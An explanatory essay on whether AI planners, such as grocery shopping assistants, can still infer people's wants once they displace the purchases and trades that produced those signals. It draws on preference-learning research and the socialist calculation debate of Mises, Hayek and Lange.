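# Whether AI planners can rely on the human signals that their own deployment displaces

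## The signals an AI planner learns from and what displacement does to them

An AI planner is an AI system that decides how to allocate resources for other people, based on what it has inferred about their wants and about costs. Planners could range from a shopping agent that fills one household's cart to a system that directs a whole economy's production, which nobody has built. They learn from signals, which are observations that carry information about wants, costs or quality, such as prices, reviews and ratings. Most signals are by-products of people shopping, trading, and asking and answering questions. AI systems now do a growing share of the shopping, trading and answering, so people may leave fewer records for planners to learn from.

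Suppose a grocery service's customers have picked their own food on its website for ten years, and the service has used their purchases and reviews to build a good model of who likes what. It then offers an assistant that does the shopping. Customers are pleased with it, and within a year most of them have stopped browsing. The service's new data now mostly shows the assistant's choices, so it is unclear what the service can use next year to learn about customers' preferences.

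Instacart, an American delivery company, launched an assistant called Clementine in September 2026. According to Instacart's *Meet Clementine* (2026), the assistant learns from customers' stated preferences and past shopping, and turns a request such as "order my usuals" into a cart that is ready to buy. Clementine draws on more than 1.6 billion past orders. Shipt, a competitor, announced a similar tool the same day, as Moran reported in *Instacart, Shipt launch AI-powered shopping assistants* (2026). Walmart has launched tools that also let AI agents complete the purchase, according to KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. But EMARKETER's *Grocers race to release AI assistants* (2026) found that most consumers were not yet convinced by chatbots.

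The old purchases in the grocery example are by-product signals, which customers produced while getting dinner, without being asked for data. The service could also obtain signals through elicitation, which means collecting them on purpose by asking customers what they like, paying them to compare products or running an experiment. Reviews fall in between, since a customer may write one to help other shoppers or because the service sent a reminder. Displacement means AI taking over the human activity that produced a signal. By-product signals cost almost nothing while that activity continues, but they disappear when it stops. Elicitation costs money and requires someone to know what to ask.

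### How a system infers wants

In economics, the idea of reading preferences from choices owes much to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone that far. The more common view is that a preference is a mental state and a choice is evidence of it.

Machine learning has a general recipe for using this evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person usually, though not always, picks the option she values more. In their formula the chance of picking an option rises exponentially with its value. For a shopper who faces two loaves, rye and white, it comes to

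P(rye) = exp(β × u_rye) / [exp(β × u_rye) + exp(β × u_white)]

Here u is the value of each loaf to her, and β measures how reliably her choices follow her values. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very large β she always takes the loaf she values more. The system infers u from her purchases by starting with a range of guesses and giving more weight to those that make her purchases likely.

Suppose she takes rye 73% of the time. An observer can then infer only that β times the difference in value is about 1. She may strongly prefer rye but shop carelessly, or slightly prefer it and shop attentively. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a formal proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot infer both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from observation without adding normative assumptions. Economists have the same problem. *Time will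 tell* (2018) warns that assumptions about the noise in people's choices may drive the results.

If the shop raises the price of rye until she buys the two loaves equally often, the extra she pays for rye, say 40 cents, measures how much more it is worth to her, whatever the value of β. This works because she has a binding budget, a spending limit that forces her to give up one thing to get another.

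Purchases alone don't show whether a customer avoids the store brand because they dislike the taste or because they wrongly think it contains nuts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) found that a few observed actions often fit several sets of preferences once the model allows for false beliefs and biases. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) describes a related problem, in which choices fail to reflect preferences because people find it hard to process information about what they buy. Purchases also carry no information about demand for food the shop never stocked. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes the general point that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices that people meet in real life. It adds that people have preferences for things that harm them, so a planner that interprets purchases correctly may still serve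 the customer badly.

Customers rate a meal after eating it, which gives ratings an advantage over purchases, which record only what the customer expected. But ratings also depend on expectations. Jeon and colleagues model a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a comparison between what the system did and what the person expected it to do. On that reading, a cheap knife can earn five stars for being better than its price suggested, while a good restaurant meal earns three because the customer expected more. Raters also have no budget, so a customer can give five stars to both strawberries and saffron without showing how many strawberries she would give up for a gram of saffron.

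Developers of AI systems also rely heavily on paying people to judge outputs. An evaluator sees two answers, or two proposed carts, and picks the better one. The developer trains a model to predict these judgments, then trains the main system to produce outputs with high predicted scores. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) briefly describes this procedure as part of how today's AI agents are created. Because the developer chooses the pairs, it can ask about options that nobody has seen in a shop. But each answer only gives information about how the two options differ. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach its goal by crossing a rug or by going around it. If a person prefers the route around the rug, the robot learns that the rug is worth avoiding, but not whether the goal is worth reaching, since both routes end there. Similarly, a choice between two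 carts that both contain oat milk doesn't show whether the evaluator would choose oat milk. The evaluator also isn't the person who will eat the food or pay for it.

If a service has to elicit preferences, some evidence suggests it should ask people to make choices rather than describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested how well AI agents could match people's decisions about risk. Agents that saw a person's earlier choices did better on average than agents given the person's written instructions, and choices on just two well-selected questions were enough to equal the instructions. This is encouraging for elicitation, though grocery choices involve far more dimensions than a taste for risk.

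### Four effects of displacement

Displacement can change a signal in four ways, and one service may see all of them in the same week.

Some signals stop when an AI planner takes over a task. A customer who does her own shopping searches, compares, puts a jar in the cart and takes it out again. Once she types "order my usuals", there are no search terms, rejected jars or hesitation to learn from. Hesitation is useful because a slow decision suggests that the options were close in value, and *Time will tell* shows that response times can overcome the problem that noisy choices create. The assistant's own response time can't replace this signal because it depends on its servers, not on the customer's preferences.

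Other signals become scarcer, and the people who still produce them differ from those who have stopped. Suppose the grocery service has 10,000 customers, of whom 4,000 have children at home. Half of the families buy oat milk, as do a fifth of the other customers, which makes 32% overall. Now 90% of the families and 30% of the others hand their shopping to the assistant. That leaves 4,600 people who shop by hand, only 400 of them from families, and 23% of this group buys oat milk. The margin of chance error for a sample this large is about one percentage point, but the estimate is nine points too low. More data from the same group would not fix this. The service can correct the estimate if it knows which customers have children, but not if people hand over their shopping for reasons that are related to their tastes and missing from its records, such as being tired of cooking.

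The signal may also continue while AI produces or shapes it. Orders still arrive under customers' names and the purchase log looks normal, but it is less clear what each item shows about what the customer wants. Instacart reports that orders placed with its AI assistant, Clementine, contain more items than its typical basket. Walmart puts the increase for its own agent, Sparky, at 40%, according to Best's *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (2026). The assistants may remind people of things they need, households with big weekly shops may be the ones that use them, or the assistants may add items that customers do not much want and do not bother to remove. These explanations imply quite different things about what customers want, and basket size alone cannot distinguish them. Advertising is another possible explanation. *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant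 Clementine* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Instacart began testing ads inside Clementine in December 2026.

Shaping can reinforce itself even without advertisers. *Mitigating Frequency Bias in Next-Basket Recommendation via Deconfounders* (2022) compared a recommender's suggestions with what Instacart customers actually bought. The suggestions always contained a larger share of items the customer had bought before, and the difference was especially large late in a customer's history. If customers accept these suggestions without reading them, next year's data will show people growing more attached to their usual items, and a model trained on it will suggest those items even more. This is probably the most treacherous of the four effects, because the volume of data doesn't fall as it would if a signal stopped, so the problem is harder to notice.

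Finally, a new signal can replace the old one. When the customer types "unsalted, please" or "we're sick of lentils", the assistant learns something that a purchase might never have shown. Such a correction is still a by-product signal, because she types it to get the right groceries. Jeon and colleagues treat a correction as a choice among all the corrections the person could have made, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Uncorrected carts are harder to interpret. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it may mean that the cart was right or that its errors weren't worth the trouble of typing. As assistants improve, corrections should become rarer, and the planner will have to infer more from their absence.

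### When old data is enough

The service still has its ten years of records, which may be enough for much of its work. *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* (Li, Jullien and colleagues, 2021) tested ten methods of predicting a shopper's next basket, including several elaborate neural networks. In its Instacart data, about 60% of the items in a basket were repeat purchases. A method that just lists up to twenty of each customer's most frequent past purchases found 43% of the items in the next basket, and the best method found 47%. A planner could therefore probably use a household's history to buy staples such as milk, bananas and cat food for some time after the household stopped shopping by hand.

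The same tests also show the limits of purchase history. With twenty suggestions, no method found more than about 6% of the items that were new to the customer, while the best method for repeats found 77% of them. How much this matters depends on the shop. Repeats made up 41% of the basket at a second retailer and only 19% at a Chinese grocery store. All these tests also took place under fairly stable conditions, but households have babies, get diagnoses and lose their taste for foods they used to buy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences change and depend on context, so they cannot serve as a fixed target for a broadly scoped system. Technology changes too. If someone finds a cheaper way to make a good, records of what people bought at the old price are of little use for predicting how much they will want at the new one.

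Scarcity can change quickly. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) describes the company's model for predicting which products a store would have in stock. A measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when customers began to hoard toilet paper and staple foods. Engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, accepting less data so that it would be more recent. They also updated the predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the measure had recovered to about 85%.

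The repair depended on fresh data from delivery workers, who marked each item as "found" or "not found" while they walked the aisles. The engineers retrained the model on these marks, which had also exposed the failure. With only the pre-pandemic records, the company could not have fixed the model and might not have known it was failing. Old data is enough while tastes, technology and scarcities stay the same, but a planner needs some current signal to find out whether they have changed.

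### An older form of the question

Economists fought over a similar problem in the socialist calculation debate. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a planner without markets for capital goods could not calculate efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, and in 1945 Friedrich Hayek replied with an essay on knowledge scattered among many people. AI has reopened the debate. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI calls for a reappraisal of Hayek's assumptions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that any planner can collect enough data, in a working paper discussed in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025). The planners in the original debate were to replace capital markets through public ownership, whereas the grocery service replaces shopping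 by offering something more convenient. But both need information that people used to produce by doing what the planner takes over.

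## How market prices come to carry information

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) assumed that socialist planners could find out what people want to consume. He imagined a state that owns every factory, mine and machine and gives people coupons for food, housing and amusements. People then trade what they receive. Beer drinkers swap their soft drinks for more beer, and one cigar might exchange for five cigarettes. Money can still circulate. The planners can watch these trades and produce more of what people want. Mises also granted that the planners could decide that they prefer 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil.

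The problem Mises raised begins after that decision, when the planners have to choose how to make the wine. Nobody in this state buys or sells land, steel or machinery, so there are no factor prices (the prices of things used in production). Mises claimed that without markets for these goods, a planner cannot compare the costs of different ways of producing, a claim known as the calculation problem.

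### Choosing between two ways of making a pump

Suppose a factory can make a water pump in two ways. Method A uses 3 units of steel and 10 hours of labour, while method B uses 1 unit of steel and 20 hours. If s is the price of a unit of steel and w is the hourly wage, then

cost of A = 3s + 10w

cost of B = s + 20w

Suppose method A makes a product with 3 units of steel and 10 hours of labour, and method B makes the same product with 1 unit of steel and 20 hours. A is cheaper when a unit of steel costs less than 5 hours' wages. If steel costs 4 hours' wages, A costs the equivalent of 22 hours' wages and B costs 24. If steel costs 6 hours' wages, A costs 28 and B costs 26. An engineer who knows only the physical quantities could rule out a method that needed 3 units of steel and 12 hours, because A does the same job with less labour. But she can't tell whether A or B is cheaper without knowing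 prices, because A uses more steel and B uses more labour.

A modern economy faces a vast number of such choices at once. The economist Don Lavoie argued in 1986 that the technically possible ways to make any good are "virtually infinite" but that relatively few of them are economical (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day*, 2022). He thought that planners without prices would find those few only by accident.

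The right choice for the pump factory depends on what other people could do with the steel. Switching from method B to method A takes 2 more units of steel and saves 10 hours of labour, so the factory would pay up to 5 hours' wages for each extra unit. Suppose a bridge builder could save 7 hours with each extra unit. If there isn't enough steel for both, the bridge builder outbids the factory, the price ends up between 5 and 7 hours' wages, and the factory uses method B. This outcome also wastes less labour, because moving 2 units of steel from the bridge to the factory would save 10 hours at the factory but add 14 at the bridge. The price that leads to this result is a by-product signal of the two firms' bidding.

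Friedrich Engels had suggested that a socialist society could count the hours of labour in each product. Mises answered with an example of two goods, P and Q, and a raw material that takes one hour per unit to produce. P needs 2 units of the material and 8 further hours, while Q needs 1 unit and 9 further hours. Both come to 10 hours, so they count as equal in labour accounting, although P uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. Mises added that an hour of skilled work is not equal to an hour of simple work, and the exchange rate between them comes from the market the planners want to replace.

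Large firms plan internally and can still find out which of their branches waste money because, as Mises pointed out, each branch keeps its accounts in prices that form in outside markets. He said the same of state-owned companies in a market economy. But he denied that a true price could form when a state coal syndicate sold to a state iron syndicate, unless each owned what it traded. Lange later disputed this. Today's AI planners are in roughly the same position as the large firm. A shopping assistant can compare the costs of two dinners because other people's trading still sets the prices.

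Mises also asked whether planners could keep using the last prices from before the market closed. He thought they could in an economy where nothing changes, but real economies change constantly. He expected socialism itself to level incomes, which would change what people buy and therefore what it makes sense to produce. Experience from the old market would help only "for a time". Instacart's predictions of what stores had in stock failed for much the same reason in March 2020.

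### Knowledge scattered among many people

Mises wrote mainly about how a planner could compare costs. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked who has the facts needed for that comparison. He wrote that finding the best plan would be purely a problem of logic if one mind knew everybody's preferences, all the available resources and every technique. But these facts are scattered among people who each know a few of them.

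Hayek was thinking mostly of what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows that a machine will stand idle or that a certain worker has a skill nobody is using. Such facts may matter for only a few days. Hayek argued that they can't reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to count things together despite small differences between them. A table might list forty idle lorries in a region without showing that one is refrigerated, in the right town and free until Thursday.

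Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the person on the spot. But that person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek's best-known example shows how prices supply that knowledge. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of tin disappears. Tin becomes more expensive, so its users start to economise. Demand then rises for substitutes, and for substitutes for those substitutes. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although hardly any of them know what happened. In the pump example, a rise in the price of steel from 4 to 6 hours' wages makes the factory switch from A to B. The price also gives the factory a reason to switch, which is why *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* describes a price as both a message about scarcity and a motivation to act on it.

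Hayek thought it significant that tin users don't need to know why tin has become scarce. For a planner this is a limitation as well as an advantage. A flooded mine may reopen in the spring, while a new industrial use may keep growing for ten years, and a planner deciding whether to build a tin-free factory can't tell from the price alone which has occurred.

Readers disagree about how far Mises and Hayek were making the same argument. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* says that Mises also stressed the poor incentives under socialism, and that Hayek went further by arguing that planners would lack the information they need even if incentives were no problem. Kirzner, in *The Economic Calculation Debate*, noticed another difference. A reader of Mises's 1920 essay could easily conclude that he thought market prices were usually close to equilibrium,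 the point at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. Both men put more weight on change and discovery around 1940, after economists such as Lange had answered them. Lavoie, who wrote a history of the debate, held that the later texts restate the original argument more clearly. Kirzner agreed that Mises and Hayek had not retreated, but thought they had come to understand their own view through the debate.

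For an AI planner, the important difference between Mises and Hayek is over whether a planner with all the facts could compare resources without market prices. Read strictly, Mises's argument implies that even a planner with complete technical knowledge would lack a common unit for steel and labour. Hayek thought that a single mind with all the data could calculate "rates of equivalence" between resources and plan with those. Hayek seems to be right. A planner that knew both firms' methods could work out that a unit of steel saves 7 hours of labour at the bridge and 5 at the pump factory, without anyone trading steel. Mises conceded that planners might value an input by calculating what people would lose without it, but he denied that they could turn the result into a money price.

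To value steel, a planner with perfect records of what consumers buy would still need to learn about the mines, the furnaces and the bridge builder's alternatives. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had argued that consumers, by valuing consumer goods, also value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that the value of steel depends on its supply as well as on the demand for pumps and bridges, and that no one person knows all of these facts.

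### How few numbers a market needs

Economists later turned part of Hayek's argument into a theorem. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) credit the theorem to Leonid Hurwicz and to Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, and a further proof to James Jordan. The theorem compares procedures for allocating goods by the size of their message space, roughly the number of separate quantities people must communicate.

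*Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design* (Maskin, 2015) considers a market in which people trade fixed stocks of goods. If the goods are bread, wine and cloth, each person sees the prices and reports how much of each good she wants to buy or sell. Only relative prices matter, so two numbers are enough to describe the prices of all three goods. Two numbers are also enough for her report, because her budget determines the third. With r goods, each person needs to know r − 1 numbers and report r − 1 numbers. To describe her preferences in full, she would have to compare every possible combination of bread, wine and cloth.

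The theorem shows that any procedure that always reaches a Pareto-optimal result, one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, requires people to know and report at least as many numbers as the market does. Jordan showed that if the procedure must also leave everyone at least as well off as before trading, only the market achieves this minimum. Maskin's version leaves out production, which was what Mises cared about, but *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the result to economies with production.

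The result depends on several conditions:

- There are no externalities. Each person cares only about what she herself consumes, so pollution and public goods are outside the version that Maskin explains.
- Preferences are convex. If a person likes two bundles equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much. This fails for someone who would be equally happy with a flat in Rome or a flat in Oslo but has no use for half of each.
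- Small errors in a message must not drastically change its meaning. Otherwise people could pack many numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.1999 stood for 0.19 and 0.99. An error of one in the last digit would give 0.2000, which stands for 0.20 and 0.00.

Because of tricks like this, whether the theorem holds also depends on how one measures the size of a message. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, found that it holds under some definitions, including the one he considered most appealing, and fails under others.

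A short list of prices may not be enough to find the most valuable allocation when goods are indivisible and their values depend on one another. A bidder for radio licences may want two neighbouring regions together and have little use for either alone. Nisan and Segal point out that 30 such items form more than a billion possible bundles, and that fully describing one bidder's preferences takes a number for each bundle. They proved that any procedure guaranteed to find the most valuable allocation must, in the worst case, communicate at least that much.

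Nisan and Segal also proved that any procedure that reliably finds the best allocation by questioning people must discover prices that support the allocation, meaning prices at which each person would choose what the procedure gives her. This is true even if everyone answers honestly. An AI planner that used such a procedure would therefore end up with the information that prices contain, whether or not anyone had traded. Nisan and Segal see one hope of avoiding enormous amounts of communication, in knowing beforehand that preferences belong to a limited class. An AI planner with ten years of purchase records may have some of this knowledge and could perhaps manage with far fewer questions, as long as the records still describe its customers.

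The theorem measures the communication needed to confirm that an allocation is efficient, but doesn't explain how a market arrives at the right prices. A separate 1985 result by Robert Wilson, cited in Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), gives some support to the idea that trading can find them. In double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit offers, prices come to reflect all of the traders' private information as the number of traders grows.

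### Whether trading creates knowledge

These results all assume that people already know their own preferences and circumstances, so they support the claim that prices summarise existing knowledge. Hayek later made the bolder claim that competition produces knowledge that would otherwise not exist or not be used. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002, translated from a 1968 lecture) compares competition to a sporting event or an examination, which would be pointless if everyone knew the winner beforehand. Hayek complained that economists usually start with a given list of scarce goods, although competition has to discover which goods are scarce and even which things are goods.

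Part of Hayek's argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people use in acting but cannot fully state. The idea owes much to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. *F.A. Hayek on the Discovery, Use and Transmission of Knowledge* (Howes, 2020) applies it to firms, where people learn their craft and get to know their colleagues and customers without writing down much of what they learn. Hayek thought that people could not list many of their skills for a government agency. He especially meant the ability to notice opportunities, which is useful only when prices show what other people want.

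According to Kirzner's *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* (1984), Hayek went further in 1979 and argued that a person discovers what she knows only when she faces a problem where it helps. If butter doubles in price, a baker might experiment for a week and find that she can make a good tart with half as much. A survey taken the week before would miss this, however honestly she answered it. AI might codify some of her skill by observing her work, but only if she is still baking and has a reason to experiment.

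Kirzner distinguishes between information that a planner knows it lacks and ignorance that it is unaware of. He describes someone who looks for a man's telephone number without realizing that the man is in the same room. A better search method would not help, because the searcher has misunderstood what he needs. Central planners have this problem on a larger scale, since they don't know which of the facts scattered across the economy they are missing.

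Kirzner argued that profit draws attention to pricing mistakes. If apples sell for $1 in one town and $2 in the next, anyone who notices can buy in the first and sell in the second, which brings the prices closer together. The information comes from prices being wrong and people having something to gain by noticing. But Kirzner admitted that "we know very little" about how profit opportunities attract attention. An AI system that compares millions of prices might notice the difference faster than any merchant, but it could not do so if nobody were trading apples in the two towns.

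The effect of displacement depends on which of these claims is true. If prices only summarise what people already know, an AI planner can try to get the same facts in other ways, such as asking the shipper about empty space or putting sensors in warehouses. Displacement would then make information harder to get, perhaps much harder. But if people learn some things only by trading and choosing, displacement prevents them from learning those things, and asking them later will not help. Suppose celery becomes expensive, so a shopper tries fennel and loves it. If an assistant had bought frozen celery instead, she might have truthfully told it a year later that she had no interest in fennel.

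Hayek thought nobody could directly test the benefits of competition in the cases that matter, because if we don't know the facts that competition is supposed to discover, we can't check how many it has found. He relied instead on comparing societies that use competition with those that don't, and thought history clearly favoured competition. But these societies differ in many other ways, and the comparison can't show whether trading creates knowledge or only makes better use of what people already knew.

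Whether choosing something changes people's preferences may be easier to test, but showing that they like things more after choosing them is not enough. A shopper might rate two jams equally, buy the apricot and rate it higher a week later. Choosing it may have changed her taste, but she may also have preferred apricot all along and rated it imprecisely the first time, or she may have enjoyed eating it.

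A better experiment would use foods participants have never tried and divide people into two groups at random. One group would make fifty choices among the foods at various prices. The other would read the same descriptions and prices without choosing. Before tasting anything, both groups would make new choices with real money. If choosing only reveals preferences, average demand should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the people who had practised choosing were willing to pay 60 cents more for fennel on average, choosing had changed what they wanted. If average demand was the same but these people contradicted themselves less often, choosing had probably helped them work out how to compare the foods. This design partly avoids Hayek's obstacle because the experimenters don't need to know anyone's true preferences in advance.

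A positive result would not show that the new preferences were good for people. What firms learn may not be good for people either. For example, a snack company may discover a recipe that customers find hard to stop eating. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) distinguishes using dispersed knowledge from creating new knowledge through innovation, and argues that the benefits of innovation are ambiguous because nobody can predict its consequences.

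### When prices mislead

The choices a person makes on a limited budget let a planner compare that person's wants with each other, but not with the wants of someone richer. If one household will pay $6 for a litre of milk for its cat, and another can afford only $2 for a litre for its child, the milk goes to the cat. Mises's remark that levelling incomes would change all economic data implies that prices depend on who has money. Hayek accepted in his 1968 lecture that markets don't generally satisfy the ends most people consider more important before less important ones. An AI planner that allocates goods by predicted willingness to pay would also give more weight to richer people's wants, even if its predictions were perfect.

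Prices also leave out costs that fall on people outside the trade. Suppose steel sells for 4 hours' wages per unit, but each unit pollutes a river and costs people downstream the equivalent of 2 more. The pump factory chooses method A at the market price, but it should choose B at the full cost of 6. Mises recognised a similar gap. He wrote that someone calculating the profit from a waterworks can't include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through effects such as lost tourism. He didn't think this was a serious defect, because people can judge the waterfall's value directly and weigh it against the money. That is plausible for one waterfall, but much less so for small amounts of pollution from thousands of inputs, since nobody who buys a pump sees the total.

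Even without these problems, a price can be wrong. Kirzner notes that if a price is too high, producers may make goods that nobody buys. He also warned against defending markets by saying prices convey accurate information, since this assumes that people have already solved the problem of scattered knowledge. His defence relies on traders who find errors and profit from correcting them. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017) reprints a similar argument from a 1985 book by Lavoie, who held that markets never reach full coordination but use more knowledge than any single organisation can command. An AI planner that treats every price as correct would repeat the market's errors. If it also displaced the traders who correct them, the errors could last longer.

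Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept much of Hayek's account of how markets process information, but not the policies he drew from it. They treat the market as an algorithm that works well only under some institutions. Hayek himself mentioned a few of these conditions. He noted in 1945 that prices convey information less well as they become more rigid, and Maskin reports that he opposed privileged monopolies and recognised that markets cannot supply public goods.

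Liberty Fund (2017) discusses their criticism under the heading of the "nirvana fallacy", the mistake of comparing real markets with an ideal that no real institution could reach. Hayek made the same point in 1968, arguing that people should compare the market with other methods they could actually use. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to replace markets with a perfect planner, but it is less useful to someone designing an AI planner that learns from market prices. The designer has to know which prices are misleading, even if no better source is available.

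## Market socialism: replacing some markets and learning from the rest

Market socialists wanted the public to own industry, but they accepted that planners need prices. In their best-known proposal, people would still buy consumer goods and choose jobs in ordinary markets, while a planning board set the prices of steel, machines and other means of production. The board would check its prices by watching which goods ran short and which piled up. An AI planner that directed factories but learned from shoppers would depend on the same markets.

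### Barone's ministry

Barone (1908), an Italian economist hostile to socialism, supplied the mathematics behind the proposal. In *The Ministry of Production*, he imagined a state that owns the land and the fixed capital. There is no money. Instead, a ministry publishes "equivalents", the rates at which goods and services exchange for one another, and people trade their work for goods at these rates in state shops. Everyone also receives a share of the income from state property and chooses what to consume and how much to save.

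Barone asked which equivalents would serve people best, in the sense that any change to them would harm the losers more than it helped the winners. He found that the ministry must make each good at the lowest possible cost and set the good's equivalent equal to that cost. The same conditions hold under free competition. If the ministry charged nothing for its land because the land belonged to everyone, people would waste it on minor uses. Barone concluded that prices, wages, interest, rent and profit would all return under socialism, perhaps under other names.

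The ministry can know these conditions without knowing the equivalents. Barone thought that if it already knew the best way to make everything, it could collect everyone's demand schedules and calculate the equivalents on paper, a gigantic but not impossible job. But he found it "frankly inconceivable" that a ministry could work out the cheapest production methods in advance. It would have to try them on a large scale, because many methods only become cheap in a big enterprise, and then close the enterprises that failed. He thought socialists who hoped to avoid the waste of failed firms misunderstood production.

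Barone left one price, the premium paid to savers, to trial and error. The ministry first promises a premium picked at random and sees how much people save. It then checks whether the factories built with those savings could produce enough to pay the premium, and raises or lowers the premium accordingly. If it withheld part of everyone's income instead, it would have no way of knowing how much new capital was worth building.

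### Which markets Lange and Dickinson kept

Vilfredo Pareto, whose work Barone built on, calculated that finding every price in an economy of 100 people and 700 goods would require 70,699 equations, a figure Hayek (1940) quotes in *Socialist Calculation III*. H. D. Dickinson, a British economist, had once suggested that socialists solve such a system. In *Economics of Socialism* (1939), he still thought two or three thousand equations would be enough, but he had dropped the plan because the data change continually.

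Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, avoided the calculation by extending trial and error to the means of production in general, and Dickinson's book proposed much the same. Chattopadhyay (2005) explains in *Capitalism as socialism* that Lange's model keeps a "genuine market" for consumer goods and labour, in which people spend their income as they like and look for the best-paid work. The model has no market for capital goods, such as machines and steel, or for land and other productive resources apart from labour. The state owns these, and a central planning board sets the accounting prices that managers must use to calculate their costs. According to Hayek, Dickinson was less sure than Lange about leaving consumer prices to the market, and both men would have allowed small private firms.

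The board gives managers two rules. They must choose the combination of inputs with the lowest average cost, and they must expand output until one more unit costs as much as it sells for. The pump factory from the last section, which switches from method A to method B when a unit of steel costs more than 5 hours' wages, shows how this could work. If the board lists steel at 4 hours' wages, all pump factories choose A. If the steelworks then can't fill the orders, the board raises the price, which it can do without knowing how pumps are made. Once the price passes 5 hours' wages, the factories switch to B, which uses two fewer units of steel per pump.

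Lange's planning board gets its information from shoppers, workers and managers. Shoppers have limited budgets, so their purchases show what they will give up for a good. Workers show which jobs they dislike by holding out for higher pay. Managers turn these signals into orders for steel and machines, and the orders show the board which of its prices are wrong.

Lange's board does drop one signal that Barone's ministry kept. It decides by itself how much the economy should save and invest, and uses the interest rate only to divide the available capital among firms. It therefore never learns how much people would give up today to have more later.

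Critics on both sides noticed how much of the market the model kept. Chattopadhyay, writing as a Marxist, argues that an economy is still capitalist if people work for wages and have no control over the means of production, whoever legally owns the factories. Huerta de Soto (2014), in *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution*, recounts that Mises saw the return of competition as the socialists' final defeat.

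### How trial and error finds a price

The board's procedure, trial-and-error pricing, fits in one line:

new price = old price + k × (demand − supply)

The number k sets how strongly the board reacts to a shortage. Suppose that at a price p people want to buy 100 − 2p units of a good and producers offer 20 + 2p. These quantities are equal at a price of 20, when 60 units change hands. The board doesn't know this and starts at 10, with k = 0.1. People want 80 units but producers offer only 40, so the board raises the price by 0.1 × 40, to 14. The shortage falls to 24 units, and the price rises to 16.4 and then 17.84, with each round closing 40% of the remaining gap between the price and 20.

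Whether the procedure works depends on k. At k = 0.25, the board would reach a price of 20 in one step. At k = 0.5, the price would alternate between 10 and 30 forever, and with a larger k the swings would grow. A safe value depends on how sharply buyers and producers respond to prices, which the board also has to learn. Lange later acknowledged that he had assumed the process would settle.

### An AI buyer that misjudges demand

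In another invented example, an AI planner buys this good for everyone. People still want 100 − 2p units, but the AI overestimates their demand and buys 120 − 2p. Even if the board starts at the correct price of 20, the AI orders 80 units and producers offer only 60. The board sees a shortage and raises the price until it reaches 25, where the AI buys 70 units and producers supply 70.

At that price people want only 50 units, and the surplus is in their cupboards. The shops have no empty shelves and no unsold stock, so the board has no reason to change anything. The AI's records don't reveal the surplus either, since they show 70 units bought at 25, exactly as it predicted.

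Households now spend 1,750 on the good, instead of the 1,200 they would have spent at the correct price. The seventieth unit costs 25 to make but is worth only 15 to the person who gets it. Over the ten excess units, the gap between cost and value adds up to a loss of 50. The mistake also spreads, because producers order extra steel and machines to make those units, and the board treats the orders as evidence of what steel is worth.

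Lange's procedure corrects mistakes in the board's prices by comparing them with what buyers do. It can't correct the buyers' own mistakes, but in the 1930s it hardly needed to, since people who bought too much for themselves would soon buy less. An AI buying for people would learn of its mistakes only if they had a way to tell it, such as returning unwanted goods, and took the trouble to do so.

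### Hayek's objections

Hayek thought the scheme would work badly even with human buyers. He allowed that trial and error could approach the right prices if tastes and technology stayed roughly constant. But they change all the time, so he thought the important question was how fast each system adjusts. Traders can change a price as soon as they learn of new conditions, while the board has to wait for reports, check them, resolve contradictions and then notify every manager. Hayek complained that neither Lange nor Dickinson said how long a price would stay fixed.

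The same example shows how delay causes shortages. Suppose demand grows by 4 units every month, which raises the correct price by 1, and the board adjusts once a month with k = 0.1. The price eventually stays 2.5 below the correct price, which leaves buyers 10 units short every month.

Part of this objection is weaker now. Hayek assumed that the board would have to publish complete price lists from time to time, whereas a computer network can now send new prices to every factory in seconds. Lange also pointed out in the 1960s that real markets adjust slowly and tend to overshoot. Hayek called the difference in speed a matter of practical judgement and offered no measurements. But faster communication doesn't remove the need to check what managers report, especially when a manager would benefit from a different price.

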